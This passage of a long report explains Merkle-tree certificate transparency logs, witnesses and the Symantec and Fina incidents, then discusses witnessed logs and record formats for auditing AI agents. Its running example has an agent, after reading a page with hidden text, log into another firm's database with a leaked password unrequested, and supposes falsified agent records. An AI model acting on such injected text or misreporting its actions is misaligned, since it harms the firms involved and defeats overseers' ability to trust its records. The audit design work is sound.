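Logs do not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), an experimental revision of the original specification, promises only that the people concerned can detect it. If the intruder in 2011 had needed a log receipt to make the google.com certificate work, Google could have found the certificate on 10 July, seven weeks before it became public.

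### Checking one entry with three hashes

A log could link its entries in a hash chain, as some designs for agent logs do. But to check an old entry against the latest hash, a reader would have to work through everything added since. Certificate logs use a Merkle tree instead. The operator hashes the entries, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash remains, which is called the root. In this tree of eight entries, h3 is the hash of entry 3, and h1-4 covers entries 1 to 4:

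```
                      root
                /              \
          h1-4                    h5-8
         /     \                 /     \
     h1-2       h3-4         h5-6       h7-8
     /  \       /  \         /  \       /  \
    h1   h2    h3   h4      h5   h6    h7   h8
```

Suppose a reader has entry 3 and the signed root, and wants to check whether the entry is in the log. The operator sends the hashes h4, h1-2 and h5-8.

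1. The reader hashes entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hashing h3 with h4 gives h3-4.
3. Hashing h1-2 with h3-4 gives h1-4.
4. Hashing h1-4 with h5-8 should give the root.

If the result matches, entry 3 is in the tree, because nobody can feasibly construct a different entry and set of hashes that lead to the same root. The operator also puts one prefix in front of entries and another in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

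Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. For a billion entries, the proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### Proving that a log has only grown

Readers also need to know that the operator has not changed or removed anything since they last looked. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8, and the reader, writing H for the hash function, checks two equations:

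old root = H(h1-4, h5-6)

new root = H(h1-4, H(h5-6, h7-8))

If both hold, the first six entries are the same in both versions and the operator has only added two. If the operator had altered entry 2 between the two versions, h1-4 would have changed, and no single value could satisfy both equations. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof. For a log of a million entries, it needs at most 21 hashes.

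### Two histories for two audiences

Both kinds of proof share a weakness, because a reader can check only the roots it has seen. An operator, or a thief with the operator's keys, could keep two trees that share their first seven entries. Entry 8 could be a rogue certificate for google.com in the tree shown to victims and a harmless entry in the tree shown to monitors. Each tree can keep growing, and every proof within it will be valid. Laurie and colleagues concede that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

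Requiring receipts from several logs makes the attack harder. According to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), an attacker would need the secret keys of one certificate authority and two logs, or some way to force all three to sign. A criminal would struggle to do this, but a government with authority over all three companies might not.

Readers could expose a split history by comparing roots with one another. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that direct exchange between readers is hard to build and does not scale, and proposes that independent organisations called witnesses do the checking instead. For each log, a witness stores the latest checkpoint it has signed, which consists mainly of the number of entries and the root. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof. The witness signs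 the checkpoint only if the proof is valid, and readers ignore any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

In the example, a witness that has signed the tree with the harmless entry 8 will refuse to sign the other tree, because no proof can connect the two. With seven witnesses and a threshold of five, an attacker would need at least three dishonest witnesses, by the same overlap rule that protects the seven banks. The 2015 paper describes much larger groups, in which more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand collusion by 1,000 of them. Comparing roots afterwards can only reveal the attack, but witnesses prevent it because the victims would never accept the false tree.

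Witnesses do not read a log's entries, so the same witness can serve logs on almost any subject, including logs whose contents it has no right to see. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a log of device firmware, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate, so monitors have to judge that.

Chrome's current rules for certificates do not require witness signatures. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, the company itself tests whether logs are append-only and look the same from every point of view. This helps, but everyone else has to rely on Google's tests. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda notes that newer transparency logs for other purposes have stronger protection against split histories. Some of the supporting network exists, though parts of it are still being tested. For example, IPng Networks' *Certificate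 Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness offered to other developers as a courtesy.

### Why certificate authorities publish their records

Certificate authorities publish their certificates in public logs because browsers reject unlogged certificates, and customers will not pay for a certificate that browsers reject. Publishing has little other benefit for an authority, and it creates a risk that somebody will find a mistake.

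Chrome introduced this rule in stages. SecurityWeek reported that from January 2015 it applied to extended-validation certificates, which involve more identity checks. In June 2016 Google extended it to everything Symantec issued, and it has covered all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate needs embedded receipts from two logs if it lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer, and the logs must have at least two different operators. An unlogged certificate doesn't work in Chrome, but the authority that issued it has not broken Chrome's rules and faces no fine or hearing.

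In March 2023 certificate authorities issued over 150,000 certificates with invalid receipts, and both Safari and Chrome rejected them, according to SSLMate, a company that sells certificate services. Browser makers also make mistakes. In May 2022 Chrome retired some logs too early, and visitors to some honest websites saw error messages.

The participants don't have to trust one another, but they all depend on a few browser makers. Until 2022 Chrome required one receipt from a log run by Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) replaced that requirement with the two-operator rule. Google still admits logs at its "sole discretion" and can remove one "at any time, and for any reason". Log operators can argue their case on a public mailing list, but the policy does not give them a vote. This is poor governance by Ostrom's standards, but it is probably also why the system spread, because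 nobody had to wait for the certificate authorities to agree.

### What the logs revealed about Symantec

In September 2015 Google learned from the logs that Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google's staff then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After a second audit Symantec reported another 164, along with 2,458 certificates for domains nobody had ever registered, which meant its first count had covered less than 1% of the total.

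In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the public logs and posted about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, as Symantec later acknowledged. The investigation that followed went beyond the logs. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about their security problems for some time.

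Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that several browser makers agreed to withdraw their trust in Symantec's certificates gradually. Chrome began rejecting the older certificates in spring 2018 and was due to reject the rest that October. Symantec chose to sell its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert instead of building new infrastructure. The gradual timetable gave websites more than a year to replace their certificates, time that DigiNotar's customers did not get.

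Ayer could examine Symantec's certificates without the company's permission, a contract or a subpoena. None of the other arrangements for sharing security data gives an outsider as much access to a company's mistakes.

### Eighteen months in plain sight

Public logs are of little use if the people they concern don't read them. Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a service that turns website names into internet addresses. In September 2025 it learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission since February 2024. Fina had revoked some of them within minutes, but three were still in force, including one from May 2025.

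Cloudflare operates certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers about unauthorized certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), it admits three failures. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were too weak for the number of alerts its many domains produced. Because of this noise, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

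Outsiders noticed the certificates instead. Someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September, and two people reported them to Cloudflare, whose staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September finally reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later. Fina revoked the remaining certificates the next morning.

Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used them in an attack. But Cloudflare calls the detection lucky. Most software that looks up internet addresses does not check for log receipts, so some of it would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them. Chrome, Firefox, and Apple and Android devices did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's software did.

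Like many recipients of threat indicators, Cloudflare had the data but lacked filters good enough to find twelve entries among everything else.

### What a log costs to run

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. That growth made the original kind of log expensive to run. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the organisation's cloud costs at nearly a million dollars a year, mostly because it kept the logs in large databases. Each six-month portion of a log took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and readers who tried to download a whole log could overload it.

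Another weakness of the old logs was that they issued a receipt immediately but only had to add the certificate later, conventionally within 24 hours. Several important logs missed this deadline, and a browser maker can stop trusting a log that does.

Valsorda proposed a new log design in 2023. The operator stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 hashes or certificates each, which any file server can deliver and other servers can copy. The log also adds each certificate before it returns the receipt. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that one server handled all the writing for each of Let's Encrypt's test logs, and that Valsorda estimated the cost of his own log at about $10,000 a year. It adds that Let's Encrypt's production logs might cost more than that, but still far less than its old ones. Let's Encrypt has since switched completely to the new design, according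 to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

MerkleMap, a company that searches the logs, disputes the earlier costs in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It argues that the databases should have cost no more than $200,000 a year, and refuses to support the new design. MerkleMap is not a neutral critic, because it would have had to rewrite its software, but Let's Encrypt has not published a cost breakdown that would settle the dispute. Even at MerkleMap's figure, the new design is much cheaper.

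In mid-2025, more than a dozen log services were running, and certificate authorities operated most of them. A log operator does not need a formal audit, because anyone can test from outside whether the log is available and correct.

#### Certificates that exist only in a log

Quantum-resistant signatures are so large that they are forcing another redesign. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues calculate in *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) that two log receipts and the authority's signature would take 7,260 bytes under one standard scheme, against 192 bytes with the smallest signatures in use today. Their draft reverses the usual order, so the authority first puts the website's details in its own log, and other organisations then check and co-sign the log. The certificate consists of those details, a proof that they are in the log, and the signatures. Browsers that have recently downloaded trusted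 roots could do without the signatures.

ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, points out that under this design a certificate cannot exist outside the public tree. Co-signing would also become part of issuing a certificate. The design is still being tested. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes an experiment with Cloudflare in which an ordinary certificate backs up every new one. Google plans to invite established log operators to join in early 2027 and to open the system to other authorities from the third quarter. It also suggests that continuous outside monitoring could replace authorities' current annual audits.

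### The same tree with agent traces in it

Suppose firm A hashes every step in its agents' traces, puts the hashes in a Merkle tree, and sends a checkpoint to outside witnesses every ten minutes. The traces stay with A. Mih (2026) describes a similar design for operators' records in general, and The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) proposes witnessed logs specifically for agents. Both are drafts by individuals or small projects, and neither appears to be in wide use.

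The tree would need little storage, far less than the full traces. If A's agents took ten million steps a day, the entry hashes would fill 320 megabytes daily, or about 117 gigabytes a year. A proof for any one of that year's 3.65 billion steps would need 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

When C complains about the intrusion, A can show C the record of the step in which the agent logged in, along with a proof that A recorded it before a certain checkpoint and hasn't changed it since. A can't delete an awkward step unnoticed, because its hash stays in the tree and C can ask what the hash stands for. The witnesses learn roughly how active A's agents are, but not what they did.

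A Merkle log, which is a tree of hashes, cannot restore a lost record. Such a log would have proved that the agents' messages OpenAI wiped in July 2026 had existed, but someone would still have needed to keep a copy.

#### False entries

If A's software writes "compared prices" while the agent is logging in to C, the tree will preserve a false record. A also has up to ten minutes to rewrite a step before the next checkpoint locks it in. Signed records and evidence from hardware can reduce the risk of false records, but they don't eliminate it.

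Google can easily recognise a false certificate because it knows which certificates it asked for. C would recognise an unauthorised login just as easily, but it cannot find one in a list of hashes. A could publish a hash of every domain its agents contact, so that C could search for its own. But A's competitors could then hash every supplier's domain and find out whom A buys from. Certificate logs have a milder version of this problem, because they can reveal the names of a company's internal sites. Chrome lets companies keep the certificates for those sites out of the logs, but only their own machines will then accept them.

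For agent traces, private questions would probably work better than a public index. C could ask A whether any agent had contacted C's systems that night, and a contract or court order would require A to answer. The tree would stop A from changing its records to fit the answer.

#### Missing entries

Missing log entries are a bigger problem than false ones. An unlogged certificate is useless because the browser checks it when it is used, but an agent's action takes effect whether or not anyone logs it. C had no reason to require a log receipt when A's agent entered the leaked password. Even if C required receipts from agents, an agent with a stolen password could pass for a person. No log can account for steps that its operator never submitted. Mih promises provable "completeness" in the draft's abstract, but also sets narrow limits on what such a log establishes.

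A second organisation's count can reveal some omissions. Developer D knows how many times A's agents called its model. If D's log shows 4,100 calls for the night and A's shows 4,000, A's log is missing 100, and the two firms can discover this without sharing any prompts. The comparison would not catch steps that involve no call to D, such as a script that an agent started earlier and left running.

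### Who could turn away an unlogged agent

Browser makers were well placed to enforce logging because only a few companies make the browsers most people use, and a browser can check almost instantly that a certificate was logged, before any harm occurs. Google also had its own reasons to act, since the DigiNotar attack targeted its users, and it could run logs as well as make the browser. Nobody appears to be in that position for AI agents. Three kinds of organisation might fill part of that role, although none seems to require logging now.

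| Possible gatekeeper | What it could refuse | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | To cover an operator, or pay its claim, without witnessed logs | Operators without insurance |
| Cloud host | To keep an agent connected unless its log has a recent witnessed checkpoint | Agents on the operator's own machines or with a laxer host |
| Government or large company, as a buyer | To buy an agent service that lacks such logs | Anyone who does not sell to that buyer |

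A cloud host has the role most like the browser's. Company B carries the agent's traffic and could cut it off within minutes if the checkpoints stopped. But B often can't tell an agent from other software, and a customer that dislikes the rule can move to another host. If the large hosts adopted the rule together, they would have to show that they were not simply colluding against customers. Such an agreement is at least possible, since the browser makers agreed on a timetable for Symantec.

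The host would also have to decide what happens when the witnesses are unreachable. If it disconnected every agent, one technical fault could stop thousands of businesses, but letting them all continue would give attackers a reason to knock the witnesses offline. To keep websites available, Chrome stops enforcing the logging rule when its list of logs is more than 70 days old. For agents, 70 days would be far too long, because they can do serious damage in an hour.

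An insurer acts much more slowly, usually after the harm, but it has its own money at stake and would read the traces carefully before paying a claim. It could therefore also do some of a monitor's work. A large buyer could start soonest, since a clause in a purchasing contract needs only the supplier's agreement.

A logging rule for agents could expand in the same order as Chrome's. Chrome first applied its rule to a small class of certificates that promised extra assurance, then to one authority with a bad record, and, more than three years after it began, to all authorities. A rule for agents might start with those that hold passwords to other organisations' systems, then add operators that have already concealed an incident. Logging software would then have a few years to become cheap and routine before the rule reached ordinary office agents.

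## Formats for recording what AI agents did

A witnessed log can prove that nobody has altered an agent's record, but C still has to read the record and match it against its own. The firms need an interchange format to do that. Standards bodies, companies and individual engineers have proposed about a dozen that meet part of this need. As of December 2026, the formats designed specifically for agents are all drafts, previews or works in progress, while the finished ones serve broader purposes.

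### What the firms have to agree on

Agreeing to use JSON, the common text format for structured data, settles very little. A standard for shared audit records has to fix at least these points:

| Layer | What the standard fixes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | How software writes a record as bytes | Reordering the fields changes the hash |
| Shared meanings | What each field and permitted value means | Two firms count different events under one name |
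| Identity | Names for the agent, its operator and the record's writer | Two firms each have an "agent-7" |
| Clock and order | Time format, likely clock error, sequence of events | A reply seems to come before its request |
| Delegation | Who gave whom the task, and with what permissions | Nobody can tell whether a person authorised the login |
| Model and configuration | Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Investigators test the wrong model |
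| Integrity | Which bytes the firm hashes and signs, and how | A genuine record fails the check |
| Handling label | Who may see the record and pass it on | A private trace ends up in a public feed |
| Retention | How long firms keep records, and what remains after deletion | A deletes its part before C asks for it |
| Versioning | How fields change over time | A search for the new field name misses old records |
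| Conformance tests | Sample records with the correct readings | Every product claims to comply, but they disagree |

Syntax matters more for audit records than for most data. `{"a":1,"b":2}` and `{"b":2,"a":1}` mean the same thing to a program but have different hashes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, therefore requires all software to put a record into one fixed form before hashing it.

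Existing rules don't require everything on the list. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another proposed format, examines eleven laws, standards and audit schemes and finds eleven kinds of logging requirement that appear in all or most of them. These include timestamps, retention, protection against tampering and identifying who acted. None of the eleven requirements covers matching one organisation's records to another's, presumably because the rules mostly address a single firm that has to satisfy an auditor.

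### Four accounts of one login

In an invented format, A's record of the moment its agent entered C's database might look like this:

```json
{
  "format": "example/1.0",
  "record_id": "A-17",
  "written_by": "gateway.firm-a.example",
  "operator": "firm-a.example",
  "agent": "price-agent-7",
  "time": "2026-12-01T02:15:04.120Z",
  "clock_error_ms": 2000,
  "previous_hash": "9c1e...",
  "task": "A-1",
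  "outside_inputs": ["A-6"],
  "model": "firm-d/model-4.1",
  "model_request": "req-58213",
  "config_hash": "47be...",
  "action": "tool_execution",
  "connection": "203.0.113.7:49152 > 198.51.100.20:5432",
  "outcome": "completed",
  "handling": "TLP:AMBER",
  "keep_until": "2027-12-01",
  "signature": "MEUC..."
}
```

Record A-1 holds the original task, to compare suppliers' prices, so a reader can see that nobody had asked for a database login. Record A-6 holds the web page with the hidden text, which the agent read eleven steps earlier. Listing A-6 gives an investigator a place to look, though it doesn't prove that the page caused the login. A gateway wrote the record because an agent could leave things out of its own log.

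C's record of the login contains the same connection, but C doesn't know whose it was. The other firms' records supply the missing links:

| Firms | What appears in both records | What the match shows |
|---|---|---|
| C and B | Address, port and time of the connection | The login came from a server that A rents |
| B and A | The same connection | Which of A's agents made it |
| A and D | Model request req-58213 | What the model received and returned before the login |

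The port number, 49152, is easy to leave out, but records of the same connection are hard to match without it. If the clocks at B and C can each be wrong by two seconds, their records of one connection can differ by up to four seconds in either direction, which gives a window of eight seconds. If A's server opens five connections a second, about 40 fall within that window, and the port will usually identify the right one. References are also better than clocks for establishing order. D's reply to req-58213 contained the request for the login, so it must have come before the login, even if the timestamps show the opposite order.

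Engineers normally avoid this kind of matching by passing an identifier along with each request. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that each write a separate log. Tracing a request from one agent to the next currently requires joining the logs, but if the agents passed on an identifier, engineers could trace it directly. That works among agents that cooperate, but an agent breaking into C has no reason to send an identifier, and C's database would probably ignore it.

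### What "blocked" and "tool call" mean

Suppose B reports that it blocked 60 connections because its firewall dropped them before they reached C. C reports that it blocked 40, but by "blocked" it means that it ended the sessions after an alarm. A joint summary would list 100 blocked attempts, and most readers would wrongly conclude that nobody got in, when intruders were inside C's systems 40 times. A third firm that is testing a new filter might mark as "blocked" everything the filter would have stopped if it had been switched on.

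Sharif's draft uses "denied" for an action that a policy or permission check stopped. It also requires firms to state whether they wrote each record before or after the action. Firms have to record a denial beforehand, because a denial logged afterwards is not evidence that the check stopped anything. "Success" means only that the policy allowed the action if the record was written beforehand, but that the action worked if it was written afterwards. Firms should write both records for the riskiest actions under the draft, so a program that counts every "success" would count one action twice.

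A denial can also happen because no rule covered the request. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for connecting agents in large computing clusters, proposes recording such cases as an implicit "default-deny". An auditor could then tell these cases apart from denials based on a written rule.

"Tool call" is more ambiguous, because it can mean the model's request for a tool or the run of that tool by other software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes the request in its record of the model's reply, and OpenTelemetry defines a separate record for running the tool. If D counts requests and A counts runs, their totals can differ even when both are honest. For example, suppose D's model makes 100 requests. A's software refuses five and runs twelve of the others a second time after network errors, so A logs 100 − 5 + 12 = 107. Someone comparing the totals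 to find missing records would suspect tampering.

What a firm records also depends on where it attaches its recorder. Khare, writing about a recorder called AgentTrace, explains that a proxy records only the requests that pass through it, and a wrapper around a function records only that function. If one tool call starts a script that runs 400 commands, A may log one event while C logs 400.

### The main candidates

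#### OpenTelemetry and OCSF

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the facts engineers want most often, such as the provider, the model requested, the model that replied, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) used. Each model call, tool run or agent run becomes a "span", one timed step in a trace. *The Two-Ledger Model* (November 2026), a paper on tracking the cost of agents, notes that the conventions now also cover MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools.

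OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still officially in development. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The field names also keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. In *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software to keep the old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. This avoids breaking customers' systems, but A and D could both follow OpenTelemetry and still use different names for the same field.

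The conventions standardise how an agent's actions are described, but they don't provide proof that the descriptions are true. They also don't guarantee enough detail to repeat what an agent did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that two tools can both record that a model call happened without recording enough to reconstruct what it changed. It recommends starting with the shared names and adding documented fields where a firm needs them.

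Security teams have a separate vocabulary, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). Amazon's cloud division, Splunk and other companies launched it in 2022, and it joined the Linux Foundation in 2024. Each OCSF event belongs to a numbered class, such as authentication or network activity, and has standard fields for its time, severity and result. The list of results separates "blocked" from "dropped" and "quarantined", which would help with the 100 attempts. Anything that doesn't fit goes into an "unmapped" field.

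OCSF is in daily use and suits B's record of the connection and C's record of the login, but its long-standing classes fit the hidden text and the agent's plan poorly. OpenTelemetry would suit A and D better, so even if all four firms adopted established vocabularies, they would probably be split between two.

#### ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) is a draft international standard, numbered 24970. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, it defines logging capabilities, requirements and an information model (a list of what a log should contain), for use alongside a risk-management system. The four firms would probably still need a file format before their software could exchange data.

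National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and the European catalogue gives June 2027 as the publication date. A second European draft, *prEN 18229-1*, also covers logging, and iTeh Standards lists it for May 2027. Both drafts are meant to help firms meet the record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act.

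#### SCITT and the agent drafts

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the SCITT architecture as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It extends the design of the public certificate logs to signed statements about anything. A firm labels each statement with its own name, a subject and the type of content. A "transparency service" checks the signature and applies its own admission rules before it logs the statement and returns a receipt.

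A statement can contain a hash in place of the data. Firms can also agree on a shared subject, such as an incident number. A, B, C and D could each register their records under that number, using different services if they didn't trust the same one, and an investigator could collect all four sets.

Like other logs, a SCITT log can contain false statements and omit ones that a firm withheld. It may also list statements in a different order from the one in which firms signed them. The published text takes its examples from software supply chains and does not specify what an agent's record should contain.

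*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* is meant to fill that gap. It describes a whole session as a list of messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, with identifiers that link each result to its call. Its designers want firms to be able to translate logs from different vendors' agents into this common format. But a tool result's status can be any text, so "blocked" would remain ambiguous. The section on which lines of code an agent wrote also has not yet been tested on real sessions.

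The draft fits poorly with the SCITT architecture in how it stores the summary of a session, which includes the start time and the agent's vendor. The draft puts this summary in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, so anyone who passes the record on can change it without invalidating the signature. A SCITT service has to empty that part before logging the statement, so the summary would not reach the log. The signed contents can repeat the same facts, but a reader who receives only a hash of those contents can't recover the facts from it.

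Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* uses one record for each action. Each record has twelve required fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, and the hash of the previous record. It stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of their text. The design is simple enough for a small firm to implement, but it doesn't allow branches, so an agent that splits its work into ten parallel searches needs ten separate sessions.

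Both agent formats are Internet-Drafts from August 2026. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), another Internet-Draft from that month, proposes combining signed records of actions with evidence from hardware. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF has not endorsed any of the three.

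#### TRACE

TRACE is about the machine the agent ran on. Some processors can sign a measurement of the software they have loaded, which is called attestation. A TRACE record combines that measurement with the agent's identity, the model, a hash of the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data, and a count and hash of the tool calls. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* lists support for certain Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware and warns that the format may still change in ways that break existing software. The record also shows whether the software was enforcing its policy, which could expose a filter that appeared to block but didn't. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the software signs one record per session by default, but a firm can choose one per call.

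On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) took over TRACE from OPAQUE, which had developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. That suggests real interest, although automated systems that repeatedly download the same package can inflate such figures.

TRACE could show C that A's gateway was running the software and policy that A claims, but not that the policy was good. D's model ran on D's machines, so an attestation from A's server would not cover it, and A would have to repeat whatever D told it about the model. Someone who extracted a processor's secret keys, as researchers did in 2025, could forge the evidence.

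| Format | Most useful in the invented case for | Status in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | A's and D's records of model and tool calls | In development | No proof that records are genuine |
| OCSF | B's connection and C's login | In use | Poor fit for instructions and reasoning |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Deciding what each firm should log | Final draft by June | Probably needs a separate file format |
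| SCITT | Proving who registered which record | Published in June | Does not define an agent's record |
| *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* | A's whole session | Individual draft | Outcomes are free text |
| *Agent Audit Trail* | Each permission check and action | Individual draft | Awkward for parallel work |
| TRACE | The software and policy on A's server | Version 0.1, preview | Needs certain hardware |

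### What gets lost in conversion

If firms use seven formats, converting directly between every pair takes 7 × 6 = 42 converters, counting each direction separately. With a common format, 14 are enough, one to and one from the common format for each of the seven. But every record then goes through two conversions, and either can lose information.

No study appears to have measured how much information agent records lose when firms convert them between these formats. The closest work is *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which tests whether an agent's logs are good enough to find where a failure began. It removes one kind of information at a time, such as identities, decisions or the links between events, and measures which questions investigators can still answer. This is a better test than counting the fields that remain, because losing one link between events can matter more than losing several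 token counts.

Work on ordinary software shows that formats can differ in structure as well as in names. *Interoperability From OpenTelemetry to Kieker* (2025) describes converting OpenTelemetry traces from a demonstration web shop for use in Kieker, a monitoring tool. The conversion worked well enough to draw diagrams of which component called which. But Kieker follows one line of activity through a program, while OpenTelemetry allows for several services working at once. Traces from an agent that runs searches in parallel would be difficult to convert for the same reason.

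Some information is lost before any conversion. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing groups of agents, found that the agent framework LangGraph dropped the token counts for one kind of model call, even when the provider had supplied them. Missing token counts complicate billing, but if a framework dropped D's request numbers in the same way, A and D could no longer match their records.

Converting A-17 to *Agent Audit Trail*, for example, would leave four items without a standard field: the model request number, the list of outside inputs, the likely clock error and the handling label. A could put them in the free-form part of the record, but C's software might not read that part. The conversion would also hash the tool's parameters, so C could no longer search the record for its own address.

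Converting a signed record to another format also invalidates its signature, even if every fact is preserved, because the signature covers the record's exact bytes. Firms therefore have to keep the signed original and treat the converted copy as an index to it.

### Showing C some fields and hiding others

A may be willing to show C when its agent logged in, but not which suppliers it was comparing. If A signs the record as one block, C can check the signature only by seeing everything. A can avoid this by hashing each field separately, together with a long random number called a salt:

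1. For each field i, A picks a new salt sᵢ and computes cᵢ = H(sᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ).
2. A signs the list of hashes c₁, c₂, … cₙ and keeps the salts and values to itself.
3. To reveal the time of the login, A gives C the signed list and the salt, name and value of that one field.
4. C computes the hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature on the list.

SD-JWT, a format for digital credentials, already works this way. The salt stops C from recovering a short value by hashing likely guesses, because if the salt is a random 128 bits, C would have to try 2¹²⁸ salts for every guess. Sharif's draft hashes tool parameters without a salt, so short ones, such as a supplier's web address, can be guessed.

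Separate salts also let A delete one value without losing the rest of the record. If a customer asks A to erase a name, A can destroy the name and its salt. The remaining hash reveals practically nothing, and the signature on the list stays valid. In Sharif's draft, A would replace the whole record with a "tombstone" that keeps the old record's hash, so the hash chain stays valid. Nobody could then check what the record had contained, and A could use a privacy request as a pretext for removing a step it wanted to hide.

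Hashing each field separately takes extra storage. A-17 has 18 fields besides the signature. With a 32-byte hash and a 16-byte salt for each field, that adds 864 bytes, or about 8.6 gigabytes a day for a firm whose agents take ten million steps daily. Most firms could store that, and they could save much of the space by using a single hash for fields that are rarely separated.

Hidden fields still leak information:

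- C can count the hashes, and if every record has its fields in the same order, C can tell which ones A is withholding.
- Two recipients who compare their copies can see from the signature that they have the same record. Birkholz and colleagues recommend session identifiers that outsiders can't link, but these don't hide a shared signature.
- The number and timing of records can reveal how busy the agents are, how long they work and how often they fail, even if all the contents are encrypted.
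- A SCITT log can reveal the order in which a firm produced and uploaded its records.

A can also reveal only the fields that make it look good. It can't change a value after signing, but it could show the time of the login and hide the outside inputs. An agreement among the firms could list the fields a member must reveal after an incident. For C, those would be the time, the connection, the outcome and any outside text the agent had read.

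### Too many standards

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and say that firms are unsure which to follow. People drafting standards can also lose track of existing ones. Sharif's draft describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for the life cycle of AI systems, but that standard is titled *AI system logging* and covers many of the same topics as the draft.

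TRACE also has competitors. *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (OVERT, 2026), which has a similar aim, appeared in March, and *Evidence Envelope Specification* (Emirdag, 2026) followed in April. Oracle's *Open Agent Specification Tracing (Agent Spec Tracing)* defines its own events and spans for agents, as does OpenTelemetry.

Companies have commercial reasons to propose standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes OPAQUE as a vendor of confidential computing, and AMD and Intel make processors that support it. These companies know the technology well, but they would also sell more of their products if auditors came to expect hardware evidence. Emirdag's company runs a proprietary log service for her format, which is free to use. Neutral governance, as at the Linux Foundation, reduces this conflict of interest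 but doesn't remove it, because the companies that can spare engineers still write most of the standards.

Patents are a less visible risk, because a free document can describe a patented method. OVERT comes with a promise not to charge royalties. Emirdag's format uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes patent rights from its contributors. PyPI lists TRACE v0.1 under a Creative Commons licence that explicitly excludes patent rights, so a cautious firm would look for a separate patent promise before building on it. The IETF requires participants to disclose relevant patents they know about but allows them to charge royalties.

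Formal committees are slow. If ISO/IEC 24970 keeps to the European timetable, it will be published about 19 months after the start of the vote on its draft. OpenTelemetry changes with every release, and TRACE moved to the Linux Foundation about two months after its first public version. Formal committees could sensibly handle the fields that should hardly ever change, such as identity, time, order and integrity, because investigators may need to read those years later. Fields that describe models and tools could go in a separate, numbered extension that changes more quickly.

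#### MOSAIC and Appia

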